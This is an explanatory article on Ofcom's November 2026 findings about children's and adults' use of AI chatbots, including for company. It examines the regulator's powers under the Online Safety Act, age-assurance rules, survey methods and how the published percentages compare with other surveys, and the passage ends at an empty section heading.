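# Ofcom's November 2026 research on children, AI chatbots and companionship

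## What Ofcom published and what its job is

On 24 November 2026 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published a news release on who uses AI chatbots, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), and a discussion paper on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of children aged 8 to 17 who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the figure for adults as 64%. The news release also reported that some children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship.

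An AI chatbot is a program that answers a person in conversation. It runs on a language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far instead of using prewritten replies, so a single chatbot can explain fractions, draft a letter and talk about a quarrel.

Most of the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose products, offered for many tasks of which companionship is at most one. Other firms sell a chatbot as a companion, often with a name, a personality and a role. Novi Ltd, for example, runs a service of AI characters that had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) puts total UK visits to companion platforms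 at between 46 million and 91 million a month. These figures count visits rather than people, so someone who visits every day is counted about thirty times a month.

The two kinds of product can use the same technology, and a user can easily treat one like the other. Children of the Digital Age describes a hypothetical pupil who finishes a maths problem with a chatbot's help and then asks the same chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to them.

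### The regulator and its surveys

Ofcom, the Office of Communications, was created by a 2002 Act and now regulates telephone and broadband networks, television and radio, post, the radio spectrum and many online services. Its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) describes it as an independent public authority that answers to Parliament and the courts. Most of its money comes from fees paid by the companies it regulates. Ofcom (2024) explains that fines go to the Treasury, so imposing them does not increase its own budget.

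Ofcom asks children what they do with chatbots partly because it has a legal duty to promote media literacy, roughly people's ability to use, understand and create media. Section 11 of the *Communications Act 2003* obliges Ofcom to improve public understanding of what the electronic media carry and of how people can control what they receive, and research is one of the ways it must do this. Ofcom publishes a regular survey of children and parents, which in 2026 covered children aged six months to 17 years. Ofcom's *Children's Media Use and Attitudes* (2026) also describes a much smaller project, begun in 2014, in which researchers film interviews with the same children each year. The latest round included 17 children.

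Ofcom's work now regularly covers chatbots. In its June 2026 strategic approach to AI, Ofcom (2026) described a study of how language affects people's trust in chatbots. The study's starting point was that users, companies and institutions often talk about chatbots as if they had human qualities.

Ofcom may ask the public about any chatbot, but it may act only against services that the law puts under its supervision. The discussion papers are part of its research. They explore how people use AI, what risks might follow and what could reduce them, and they place no duties on anyone. They can still influence later rules. Ofcom drew on its work on deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings, when it drafted a code of practice on fraudulent advertising. *Artificial Intimacy* might eventually have a similar effect.

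### What Ofcom can make companies do

Ofcom's powers over online services come from the Online Safety Act, a 2023 UK law. It writes codes of practice, which set out measures that a company can take to meet its duties. Ofcom must consult the public on a draft, and the code then goes to Parliament before it takes effect. Ofcom also publishes guidance.

The codes deal with how a service works as a whole. Ofcom does not order companies to delete particular posts or close particular accounts. Its *Online safety rules* (2023) says that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints but uses them to judge whether a service is doing enough. A parent who reports one alarming conversation may therefore help to start an investigation but will not get a ruling on that conversation.

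Ofcom can investigate suspected breaches. In January 2026 it investigated whether Novi's age checks met the legal standard. According to SCL, Ofcom gathers and analyses evidence and, if it finds a failure, issues a provisional decision to which the company may respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or, for companies with qualifying worldwide revenue above £180 million, 10% of that revenue. Most fines so far have been far smaller. On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information.

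Ofcom has collected little of the money it has fined providers. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's group director for online safety, Griffiths (2026), reported 31 fines against 11 providers by 6 October, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. Griffiths explains that Ofcom began with small, risky services, the vast majority of them abroad and often without UK assets that a court could seize. He expects larger firms to be more likely to pay.

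Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers stop dealing with a site, which can cut it off from UK users. At present, Ofcom can start that process only while the site is still in breach. An unpaid fine alone is not enough, but Griffiths suggested to the committee that this could change.

None of these powers lets Ofcom decide that a new kind of product should come under the Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) states that some chatbots fall outside the Act, and that any change to Ofcom's powers is "a matter for government and Parliament". Parliament can widen the Act itself or pass a law that lets ministers do so by regulations. Ofcom can advise and supply evidence, such as the November research.

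### The Online Safety Act in outline

The general purpose of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, set out in section 1, is to make regulated internet services safer for people in the UK. The Act requires the companies that provide these services to identify, mitigate and manage the risks of harm from illegal content and activity, and from content and activity that is harmful to children.

The Act covers user-to-user services, where people can share content with other users, and search services, which search more than one website or database. It also covers services that publish pornography. The Act applies to a provider based abroad if its service has sufficient links with the UK, such as a large number of users there. It has no separate category for chatbots, so whether a chatbot is covered depends on what it can do.

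The duties took effect in stages. The dates below come from Woodhouse's briefing for members of Parliament, *The Online Safety Act* (2026); the government's explainer, *Online Safety Act*; and Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024, last updated June 2025).

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Royal assent, the formal step that makes a bill law |
| 17 January 2025 | Services that publish their own pornography must start to introduce strong age checks |
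| 17 March 2025 | Ofcom can enforce the duties on illegal content |
| 25 July 2025 | Services that children are likely to use must act on the risks to them; strong age checks now extend to user-to-user services that allow pornography |
| Mid-2027 | Expected date of full implementation |

The Act was therefore only partly in force for most of its first two years. In its annual report, Ofcom describes the year to March 2026 as the first in which it held full powers over online safety. That year it investigated nearly 100 services and imposed 18 fines. Woodhouse notes that some critics see the Act as a threat to free expression, privacy and data security, while others want it strengthened to protect children and deal with harms from AI.

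### Illegal content and content harmful to children

Illegal content is content that involves a criminal offence. The Act lists priority offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud, intimate image abuse and the promotion of suicide. Companies must take steps against these without waiting for complaints. User-to-user services must also remove other illegal material in certain circumstances, such as when a user reports it. These duties protect users of every age.

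The second category is narrower in whom it protects and wider in what it takes in. It consists of material that an adult may lawfully see but that could harm a child, meaning anyone under 18. The duties apply only to services that children are likely to use, and they come at two levels:

- *Primary priority content* is pornography, together with content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services must prevent children of all ages from encountering it.
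- *Priority content* includes bullying, abuse and hatred, depictions or encouragement of serious violence, dangerous stunts, and encouragement to take harmful substances. Here the requirement is access appropriate to the child's age, so a service may treat a 16-year-old differently from a 9-year-old.

A post that praises extreme fasting, for example, may break no criminal law, and a service may leave it up for adults. If it encourages an eating disorder, the service must keep it away from children. Some subjects include both illegal and legal content. The government's explainer *Online Safety Act* lists the promotion of suicide as illegal content but also says services must shield children from legal content that encourages it, so how a passage is classified depends on whether it amounts to an offence. Similarly, most pornography is legal for adults, but "extreme pornography" is illegal for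 everyone.

Parliament set these categories in the Act, but Ofcom must report on content harmful to children at least every three years. It published the first of these, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October, a month before the chatbot research.

### Highly effective age assurance

A service cannot easily meet a duty to keep content from children if it does not know which of its users are children. Age assurance means checking or estimating a person's age. The Act requires it to be "highly effective" on services with pornographic material, and Ofcom also expects the riskiest user-to-user services to meet that standard to protect children from other harmful content.

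Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, which is for pornography publishers, sets out the standard in two parts. The method must be of a kind that could be highly effective at correctly determining whether a user is a child, and the provider must use it in a way that is highly effective in practice. For example, software that estimates age from a face can meet the first part, but it may fail the second if it doesn't check that a live person is in front of the camera, because a child may then be able to fool it with a photograph of an adult.

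To satisfy both parts, Ofcom asks for four qualities:

- *Technical accuracy*: the method gives correct results in laboratory tests.
- *Robustness*: it also works in real conditions, including against the tricks that children can easily find and might be expected to try.
- *Reliability*: it gives reproducible results and relies on trustworthy evidence.
- *Fairness*: it avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes.

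Matching a face to photo ID, credit card checks, mobile network checks and open banking, where a bank confirms the customer's age, can all meet the standard. Debit card checks cannot, because cardholders can be under 18. Terms of service that ban children and boxes where users declare their own age also fail to meet it. Some social media companies ask users to declare their age, then use their activity to infer whether they are likely to be children. Ofcom does not accept that combination either, according to Wiggin's *Age Assurance*, a law firm's note on the regulator's recent report.

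Age estimates based on faces are least certain for people close to 18. Ofcom therefore wants providers that use them to set a "challenge age", much as shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Users whose estimated age is below the challenge age have to pass a second check. This means fewer children will pass as adults, but some adults will have to prove their age twice.

These rules were in force when Ofcom published its figures in November, but they may not cover what the children in the survey were doing. A child who had used a chatbot in the past six months could have asked it one homework question or talked to it every night, and using it for "company" could mean sharing a joke or confiding in it. The categories of harmful content listed above do not include dependence on a chatbot, and some chatbots are outside the Act whatever they say to a child. The remaining questions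 are what Ofcom counted, which of those uses could harm a child, and which law, if any, applies.

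## What "eight in ten children" measures

The "eight in ten" in Ofcom's headline refers to the 81% of internet users aged 8 to 17 who said they had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months. A child who had asked a chatbot a single question in that time would count.

### The survey

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children across the UK, and their parents, in August and September 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age. The six months therefore began in February or March and included the summer exams and part of the school holidays. The survey left out children under 8, although 93% of six- and seven-year-olds use the internet, according to Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences*, a May 2026 report that draws on several Ofcom surveys.

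The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) reported in Bengali that, of the surveyed children who had used a chatbot, 35% did so daily and 82% weekly. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the groups must overlap, and "weekly" probably means at least once a week.

Child users' two most common reasons for using a chatbot were to ask questions or follow up their interests (54%) and to help with schoolwork or homework (53%). Children could give several reasons, and 9% chose company or someone to talk to. Because the top two figures add up to 107%, at least 7% of users must have given both reasons, and up to 53% could have.

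The 64% for adults comes from a survey of 2,081 people in Great Britain and is not exactly comparable with the children's figure. bdnews24.com gives six months as the period for children but says only that the adults had used a chatbot "recently". If Ofcom asked adults about a shorter period, the gap between the two groups would look wider than it is. The adult survey also excludes Northern Ireland, but this matters much less because fewer than 3% of the UK's people live there. Including its adults would change the 64% by about two points at most.

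Press reports give different age ranges for the 81% figure. Telecompaper says it refers to children aged 11 to 17, though it gives the figure on company for ages 8 to 17. Children of the Digital Age and bdnews24.com both give 8 to 17 for the 81%, and the former has a note under its chart giving that range as the group the percentage is based on. Ages 8 to 17 are therefore much more likely to be correct. If the 81% applied only to ages 11 to 17, and half of those aged 8 to 10 had used a chatbot, the figure for the whole group would be 72%, assuming equal numbers of children at each age.

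### From users to all children

Most of the detailed percentages are shares of users, so they are larger than the equivalent shares of all children online. Multiplying by 81% converts them. For example, daily use is 35% among users, which is 0.81 × 0.35 = 0.28, or 28% of children online. The last column of the table applies the converted figures to a class of 30 in which everyone uses the internet.

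| Use of a chatbot | Share of child users | Share of children online | In a class of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all in six months | 100% | 81% | 24 |
| At least weekly | 82% | 66% | 20 |
| Daily | 35% | 28% | 8 or 9 |
| For questions or interests | 54% | 44% | 13 |
| For schoolwork or homework | 53% | 43% | 13 |

About six pupils in the class had not used a chatbot in six months, four used one less than once a week, eleven used one every week but not every day, and the rest used one daily. Fewer than half of the class used a chatbot for schoolwork, although seeing "81% of children use chatbots" beside "53% use them for schoolwork" might suggest that most did.

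The headline's "eight in ten" holds for all children as well as for children online, because the two groups are nearly the same at these ages. Ofcom reported in May that 99% of 8- to 17-year-olds go online. Even if none of the remaining 1% had used a chatbot, the share of all children who had used one would be 80%.

Real classes will differ from the one in the table. Even if pupils were drawn at random from the population, a class of 30 would usually have between 20 and 28 users. Pupils in a class also copy each other and are close in age, and AI use rises with age. In Ofcom's May figures, 56% of all 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI, compared with 66% of those aged 16 and 17. A primary school class would probably have fewer users than the table shows, and a sixth-form class more.

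The published percentages don't show how many children do schoolwork with a chatbot every day. Multiplying the 28% of children who use a chatbot daily by the 53% of users who do schoolwork with one gives about 15%, but this assumes that daily users are exactly as likely as other users to mention schoolwork, and that they do schoolwork each time. A child may use a chatbot daily for football scores and once a term for an essay. Based on the published percentages, the share of online children who use a chatbot daily and also use one for schoolwork could be anywhere from zero to 28%.

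"Daily" measures how often children use chatbots, not how long they spend on them. A child who spends ten seconds checking a spelling and one who chats for three hours have both used a chatbot that day.

### How precise the figures are

Ofcom asked about 2,000 children, not all of them, so chance affects the result. A different 2,000 would have given a slightly different percentage. The usual way to express this is a 95% margin of error, which for a simple random sample is:

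1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the proportion and *n* is the number of people who answered. For the children, *p* is 0.81 and *n* is 2,004, which gives a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. For the adults, *p* is 0.64 and *n* is 2,081, which gives 2.1 points. If Ofcom repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure.

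The gap between children and adults is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so sampling chance cannot plausibly explain it. The one-point difference between questions and schoolwork is too small to show which is more common among children. About 1,620 of the children were users, so each of those two percentages has a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. If the sample had about 200 children of each age, a result of 81% for ten-year-olds alone would have a margin of error of more than five percentage points.

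These margins are also a minimum, because the formula assumes that every child in the country had the same chance of selection and that everyone selected took part. Survey companies rarely achieve this, so they usually correct for an uneven sample by weighting the answers. For example, if too few 16-year-olds from Wales take part, the answers of those who did count for more. Weighting can remove a bias, but it makes the results depend more on a few people. If weighting left Ofcom with only as much information as a random sample of 1,340 children, the margin on the 81% would grow from 1.7 points to 2.1. For this reason, Ofcom's *Wave 2 technical report*, on a different survey of 8- to 17-year-olds, includes a section on weighting and a guide to statistical reliability.

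A larger sample would not remove other errors. Parents who let their child take part in research about the internet may differ from parents who refuse. A child may give a different answer with a parent in the room, particularly about homework. An eight-year-old may also not accurately remember what they did over six months.

Children may also have understood the word "chatbot" in different ways. In a 2025 survey, Ofcom gave children a description of livestreaming, but later warned that some might have understood it more broadly and counted other kinds of video. AI is probably harder to define than livestreaming. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) notes that many children did not appear to distinguish between AI tools. Such a child could easily leave out a chatbot they had used, or count something that was not one.

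In a separate study, Ofcom used software to track the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, which avoided relying on memory. This method can miscount visits, because Ofcom counted one whenever a site or app was open for more than a second, including accidental visits and pages that an age check had blocked. Tracking also cannot show why a child opened ChatGPT, so researchers still have to ask.

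### Why Ofcom's figure was 56% in May

Six months before the November release, Ofcom published a much lower figure from a different survey, in which 56% of children of the same ages had used AI.

| | Published in May 2026 | Published in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 56% | 81% |
| What counted | Using AI for at least one activity | Using an AI chatbot |
| Period | No limit stated | Previous six months |
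| Base | Children aged 8 to 17 | Internet users aged 8 to 17 |
| Children interviewed | 3,426 | 2,004 |
| Fieldwork | November 2025 to February 2026 | August and September 2026 |

The margin of error is about 2.4 points, so sampling error does not explain the 25-point gap. Limiting the base to children who are online does not explain it either, because almost every child of these ages is online.

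Two of the differences should have made the November figure lower. It counted only children who had used a chatbot, which is one kind of AI, in the past six months, whereas the other survey counted children who had used any kind of AI at any time. If children had understood both questions and answered them accurately, and nothing had changed between the surveys, the November figure of 81% could not have been higher than the other survey's 56%.

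The increase among children probably reflects both rapid growth in use and differences between the surveys. The two rounds of interviews were six to ten months apart, and chatbots spread rapidly in that time. Use rose among adults too, from 54% using AI tools in Ofcom's autumn 2025 survey to 64% using chatbots in the November release, but that is an increase of 10 points, compared with 25 for children.

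Earlier growth among children also looks slower in Ofcom's own figures. YouthLink Scotland's *AI is on the rise* reports that in 2025 half of 8- to 17-year-olds online said they used AI tools, so the rise to 56% took about a year. Even this comparison is imprecise, because Ofcom overhauled the survey in 2025, adding face-to-face interviews, enlarging the sample and changing questions. Ofcom describes the resulting trends as "indicative rather than absolute".

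The question's wording may account for much of the rest. Children could only say they had "used AI" if they recognised what they had used as AI. A child may know Snapchat's My AI as a contact in a list, or think of ChatGPT as a website for homework. A question about chatbots, especially one that named a few, would remind more children of what they had used. The phrase "for at least one activity" may also have excluded some use, since a child who had only tried out a chatbot might not think of that as an activity.

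Ofcom's first large survey on the subject, in 2023, gives some support to this explanation. It found that 79% of online teenagers aged 13 to 17 used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other material on request. It reported results for individual services, and half of online 7- to 17-year-olds had used My AI, which Snapchat had made free to all its users that April. The survey published in May 2026 found that only 66% of 16- and 17-year-olds used AI. The figure is probably lower because questions about AI in general get fewer yeses than questions about particular products, not because older teenagers gave up AI.

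Asking the same children the same question twice would be a better test. Ofcom's small project of filmed interviews, the basis of Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), returns to the same children each year, but 17 children are too few to show how common a habit is. How much of the 25 points is growth remains unknown, so it would be wrong to report that children's AI use had jumped by almost half since May.

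### What other surveys count

Other organisations' figures for UK children range from about two thirds to almost all, depending largely on what they count. The highest comes from Nominet, the company that runs .uk internet addresses. Its *AI and young people's Everyday lives* reports that 97% of 8- to 17-year-olds have used AI. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,018 UK children in November 2025 and weighted the results to represent the country, according to Nominet's *About the research* (2026).

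Ofcom began interviewing children for its 56% figure in the same month. The ages were the same and both samples were large, yet the results are 41 points apart, probably mainly because Nominet counted voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and the AI summaries that appear above search results. Voice assistants alone are used by 88% of eight-year-olds. Nominet's definition of an AI user includes a child who asks Alexa to play a song, but people might not think to count that child under Ofcom's.

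It is harder to tell whether search summaries count towards the November figure. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines*, a discussion paper on AI in search, classes ChatGPT as an AI chatbot and Google's AI Overviews as AI summaries. By that distinction, a child who types a history question into Google and copies the generated paragraph at the top has used AI but not a chatbot. If the child types a follow-up question and gets a reply, the exchange starts to look like a conversation. Even adults would struggle to classify some of these cases, and a ten-year-old has little reason to think about the distinction.

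AI built into other products also makes usage figures hard to interpret across Europe. A survey of more than 25,000 children in 17 countries found that about seven in ten used generative AI, according to LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026). Often they had not chosen to, because it had been added to search engines, messaging services and social media they already used. A Serbian teenager recalled first coming across it on Snapchat, where there was no separate app to install.

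The closest earlier match to Ofcom's November question is a chatbot survey for Internet Matters' *Me, Myself & AI* (2025). Internet Matters, a UK organisation that advises families on online safety, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, according to Davies's summary, also called *Me, Myself & AI*. The Decoder reports that 64% had used AI chatbots and that use had nearly doubled in 18 months. Ofcom's figure of 56% for AI as a whole came later. Compared with the 64%, the 81% of November 2026 looks like the continuation of a steady rise, although the surveys differ in age range and size and were not designed as a series.

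Rojas (2026), in *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*, reports that two thirds of the more than 6,000 UK teenagers Google surveyed used AI at least a couple of times a week. That is close to the 66% of online children who, on the calculation above, used a chatbot at least weekly. The match is partly luck, because the two surveys measured different things. Google asked only teenagers, who tend to use AI more than younger children, and counted AI tools of every kind, but its figure includes only those who used AI at least a couple of times a week, rather than once.

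Nominet's *Almost all young Brits use AI* reports that 54% of young people use AI to help with homework or studying. Ofcom's figure is 53% of chatbot users, which amounts to 43% of children online. Nearly every child in Nominet's survey used AI, so its 54% would be about the same as a share of AI users or of all children surveyed. On the wider base, the two surveys therefore differ by about 11 points, some of which may come from children who revise with search summaries or other tools that are not chatbots.

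### Whether young people lead

Ofcom's news release describes young people as leading the UK's adoption of chatbots. Children were ahead of adults by 17 percentage points, and they had also been ahead in 2023, when 31% of adult internet users had tried generative AI. But the adult figures are averages over everyone from students to people in their nineties, and use declines steeply with age.

Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) shows the decline. It summarises an autumn 2025 survey of 7,533 people aged 16 and over. Overall, 54% used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, including 79% of 16- to 24-year-olds and 74% of those aged 25 to 34. If those two groups make up about three in ten adults, roughly their share of the UK population, then about 44% of people aged 35 and over used them.

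Ofcom's survey of children the following winter put their use at 56%, barely above the average for adults and far below the figure for adults under 35. Among children, use rose with age. Together, the two surveys suggest that use climbs through the school years, peaks around the late teens or early twenties and then falls.

The same age pattern may lie behind the November figures. In 2025, chatbot use among the youngest adults was 25 points above the adult average. If that gap held in 2026, 89% of them would have used a chatbot, compared with 81% of children. This is an extrapolation, and the gap may well have narrowed as older people caught up, but children could be 17 points ahead of adults as a whole and still be behind the youngest adults.

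Both surveys included 16- and 17-year-olds, which complicates the earlier comparison. In the children's survey, 66% of them used AI, compared with 79% of all 16- to 24-year-olds in the adult survey. Use may keep rising after people leave school, when many start university or office work, or more people may have said yes because the adult survey named ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Ofcom could separate the two explanations by asking everyone aged 8 and over the same question and publishing the answers in narrow age bands.

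## What counts as using a chatbot for company

In Ofcom's November survey, 9% of children who had used a chatbot said they did so for company or to have someone to talk to. Children of the Digital Age and Telecompaper both give this as a share of chatbot users aged 8 to 17. Since 81% of children online had used a chatbot, that is about 7% of all children online (0.81 × 0.09 = 0.073), or about two pupils in a class of 30. The UK has roughly eight million children of these ages, so the national total would be around 600,000.

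About 146 of the children surveyed, or 9%, gave this answer. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so company is clearly a much less common reason than schoolwork. But 146 children are too few to break down much further. A figure for 12-year-old girls who seek company, for example, would depend on only a few children. The true share may be higher than 9%, because a child may find it harder to admit to wanting company than to wanting help with homework.

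### Roleplay, AI characters and mental health

Roleplay, in which the chatbot plays a character or acts as a person, was far more common. bdnews24.com reports that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had done it, including asking the chatbot to act like a person and make decisions. It is unclear whether this is a third of all teenagers or of those who use chatbots, but it makes little difference at these ages. If 90% of teenagers had used a chatbot, 34% of users would be about 31% of all teenagers.

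Which group the percentages are based on matters more for adults. Twelve per cent had talked with AI characters and 8% had used chatbots for mental health, but each figure could be a share of all 2,081 adults surveyed or only of the 64% who had used a chatbot.

| November finding | Published figure | Share of the whole group, if the figure covers only chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 17: company or someone to talk to | 9% | 7% |
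| Teenagers aged 13 to 17: roleplay | Just over a third | About 31%, if 90% use chatbots |
| Adults: talking with AI characters | 12% | 8% |
| Adults: mental health | 8% | 5% |

Only the first row is definitely based on users alone. If the adult figures cover all adults, 19% of adult chatbot users had talked with a character and about 12% had used a chatbot for mental health.

Neither adult figure measures how many people wanted company. A person can talk to an AI Sherlock Holmes for fun, or use a chatbot for mental health by asking it for a breathing exercise.

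### Five things that surveys run together

News stories and surveys use the word "companionship" for at least five things:

- *Seeking company*: someone opens a chatbot because they want someone to talk to.
- *Asking for personal advice*: someone asks about their own life, such as a friendship, their health or a job.
- *Roleplay*: the chatbot plays a character or acts as a person.
- *Feeling that the chatbot is a friend*: someone comes to see it this way, whether or not they were looking for a friend.
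- *Using a product sold as a companion*: someone uses an app or site that a company markets for this purpose, whatever they do on it.

The five descriptions cover a person's motive, the subject of the conversation, its form, the feeling it produces and the service it takes place on. A single conversation can therefore fit all five or just one. Adding up the percentages would count some people several times.

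The November figures show how much two of these can differ. If the survey had equal numbers of children at each age, about 1,000 of them were 13 to 17, and between 280 and 340 of those had done roleplay, depending on the base. Only about 146 children of any age gave company as a reason for using a chatbot. Even if all 146 were teenagers who had done roleplay, about half of the roleplayers, or more, would not have given that reason.

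Similarly, children who feel that a chatbot is like a friend don't always ask it for advice. In Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025), 35% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said that using one felt like talking to a friend, while 23% had asked for advice, so at least 12% felt this way without having asked for advice.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A pupil might use a chatbot for help with a maths problem and then ask it why a friend has stopped speaking to them. If Ofcom asked why they used the chatbot, the pupil would probably choose schoolwork. Whether they should also choose company depends on what happens next. One question about the friend is a request for advice. If the pupil then chats for half an hour because nobody else is around, that looks like company, but the pupil may still not think of it that way. Children of the Digital Age points out that a child who seeks advice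 may not call it companionship.

A teenager who plays a knight in a fantasy story, with the chatbot as the dragon, wants a game and is doing roleplay, possibly nothing else on the list. If they play on a general-purpose chatbot, a survey would count them only if it asked about roleplay. If they do the same thing on an app that sells AI characters, a survey that asked about companion products would count them too. If the chatbot plays an affectionate girlfriend instead of a dragon, the teenager may well be looking for company, but they would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about roleplay.

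Roleplay also has practical uses. Internet Matters found that the advice children sought ranged from what to wear to practising conversations they wanted to have with friends. If the chatbot plays the friend, the child is roleplaying as well as getting advice. A pupil who orders lunch in French from a chatbot acting as a waiter is also roleplaying.

Suppose two friends fall out and one of them asks a chatbot to decide who is right. This is personal advice, although the user wants a verdict more than suggestions. They are not seeking company, and they may have chosen the chatbot because it is not a friend of either person. Ofcom's roleplay figure might still include them, because it covered asking the chatbot to make decisions, which could mean decisions in a story or in the user's own life. bdnews24.com assumed the second meaning in its headline, which reported that teenagers now rely on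 chatbots to make decisions. The figure cannot support that claim, because it also includes teenagers who only asked a chatbot to act as a person, and they could be most of the third of teenagers it counts.

Some adults use chatbots for company and little else. In a long-running Ofcom study that interviews about 20 adults at length, some used AI for company while they worked from home, and others asked it for advice about a break-up. Ofcom put both under a heading about companionship in its summary and noted that people often treated AI as a person "unconsciously". People who do this without noticing are unlikely to report it in a survey.

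Conversely, people can use a companion product without wanting a companion. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* puts the average visit to a companion platform at 3.5 minutes worldwide. Romantic and sexual sites receive 44% of UK visits to these platforms, compared with 30% globally. Their users stay for less time and return less often than users of companions that also offer coaching, support and similar services. Some of these visitors are probably curious rather than looking for company. But the paper also found that general-purpose tools dominate relationships of this kind, so a survey limited to companion products would miss most people who have such a relationship.

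### Whether seeking company has grown

The most useful comparison for the 9% is Ofcom's survey from the previous winter, published in May 2026. It asked a similar question, whether children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", and 11% said they had. At first sight, using chatbots for company seems to have become slightly less common.

In its news summary, Ofcom wrote that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI for company, which reads as a share of all children. The full report, published the same day, gives the figure as a share of children who use AI, as does PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. The full report is the better source. Since 56% of children used AI, 11% of users is about 6% of all children.

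| Ofcom survey of 8- to 17-year-olds | Share of users | Share of all children or children online |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | 11% of AI users | 6% |
| August and September 2026 | 9% of chatbot users | 7% |

The share of AI users who use it as a friend fell by two points, while the share of all children who do so rose by one. The second comparison is more reliable because the change of wording, which probably inflated the number of users, would matter much less for children who use AI as a friend. A child who confides in ChatGPT every evening is likely to say yes to almost any question about using AI. The one-point rise is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.4 points.

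The two surveys give no good evidence that the share of children using chatbots for company changed in either direction. They would show a fall of about a third, from 11% to 7%, if the 11% were a share of all children, but it isn't. Many more children said they had used a chatbot, but the additional users seem to have used them mainly for other things.

Ofcom found a similar result among adults. In autumn 2025, 12% of adults who used AI tools did so "for conversational purposes", which is 6% of all adults. Among 25- to 34-year-olds, it was 19% of users, or 14% of the age group. If the questions measure roughly the same thing, this age group was the most likely to use AI for conversation, even though Ofcom presents young people as leading chatbot use. The November release also reports that 12% of adults had talked with AI characters, but this is a different measure, so the two figures can't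 show whether anything changed in a year.

### Why other surveys report much higher figures

Surveys that ask about friendship produce figures around three times as high as surveys that ask about company. Besides the 35% in the Internet Matters survey, The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a poll for the telecoms company Vodafone in which 31% of chatbot users aged 11 to 16 described the technology as like a friend. These children spent an average of 42 minutes a day chatting with AI. The Internet Matters figure comes from about 640 users and has a margin of error of nearly four points, so chance could explain most or all of the difference between 35% and 31%.

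Two different samples gave nearly the same answer, which suggests that about a third of child users would agree with a statement of this kind, but not that a third have made friends with a chatbot. Chatbots write in a warm, informal style, and a child may say that using one is like talking to a friend in the way that someone might say it of a good podcast presenter. Children also tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys, whereas Ofcom's 9% had to pick company from several reasons. The gap between 9% and 35% therefore comes mostly from the difference in the questions.

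Everyone in the Internet Matters survey answered the same question, so differences between groups within it are more likely to be real. Half of the users classed as vulnerable said using a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. Twelve per cent of users said they had no one else to speak to. That answer is closer in meaning to seeking company, and the percentage is closer to Ofcom's.

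The highest figure comes from the research institute Autonomy. Its *Me, myself and AI* (2025), which shares its title with the Internet Matters report but is about AI companions, found that four in five young people in the UK had used one. According to Ofcom, 79% of 16- to 24-year-olds used AI tools of any kind that autumn. If both figures are right and the age groups are similar, almost every young person who used AI had used a companion. This is plausible only if "companion" includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, in which case the figure is close to a measure of overall AI use.

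Gallup, the American polling company, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

| Survey | Ages | What it counted | Share of users | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, November 2026 | 8–17 | Company or someone to talk to | 9% | 7% |
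| Ofcom, May 2026 | 8–17 | Someone to talk to, or "as a friend" | 11% | 6% |
| Ofcom, April 2026 | 16 and over | Conversational purposes | 12% | 6% |
| Internet Matters, 2025 | 9–17 | Feels like talking to a friend | 35% | 22% |
| Vodafone, 2026 | 11–16 | Would describe it as like a friend | 31% | 25% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | – | 33% |
| Autonomy, 2025 | Young people | Used an AI companion | – | About 80% |

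Gallup's 33% is a share of all the young people it surveyed, so it is best compared with Ofcom's 7% of children online, which makes it nearly five times as high. Age probably explains some of the gap, because Gallup left out everyone under 15 and included people in their early twenties. But age is unlikely to explain all of it, because even among British 25- to 34-year-olds, the group most likely to use AI for conversation in Ofcom's adult survey, only 14% did so. The rest must come from differences between countries, growth in use since 2025 and what people understood by "companion", but we can't tell from these surveys how much each contributed. Asking Ofcom's question in Gallup's 16 countries would help to separate them.

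### Advice, secrets and mental health

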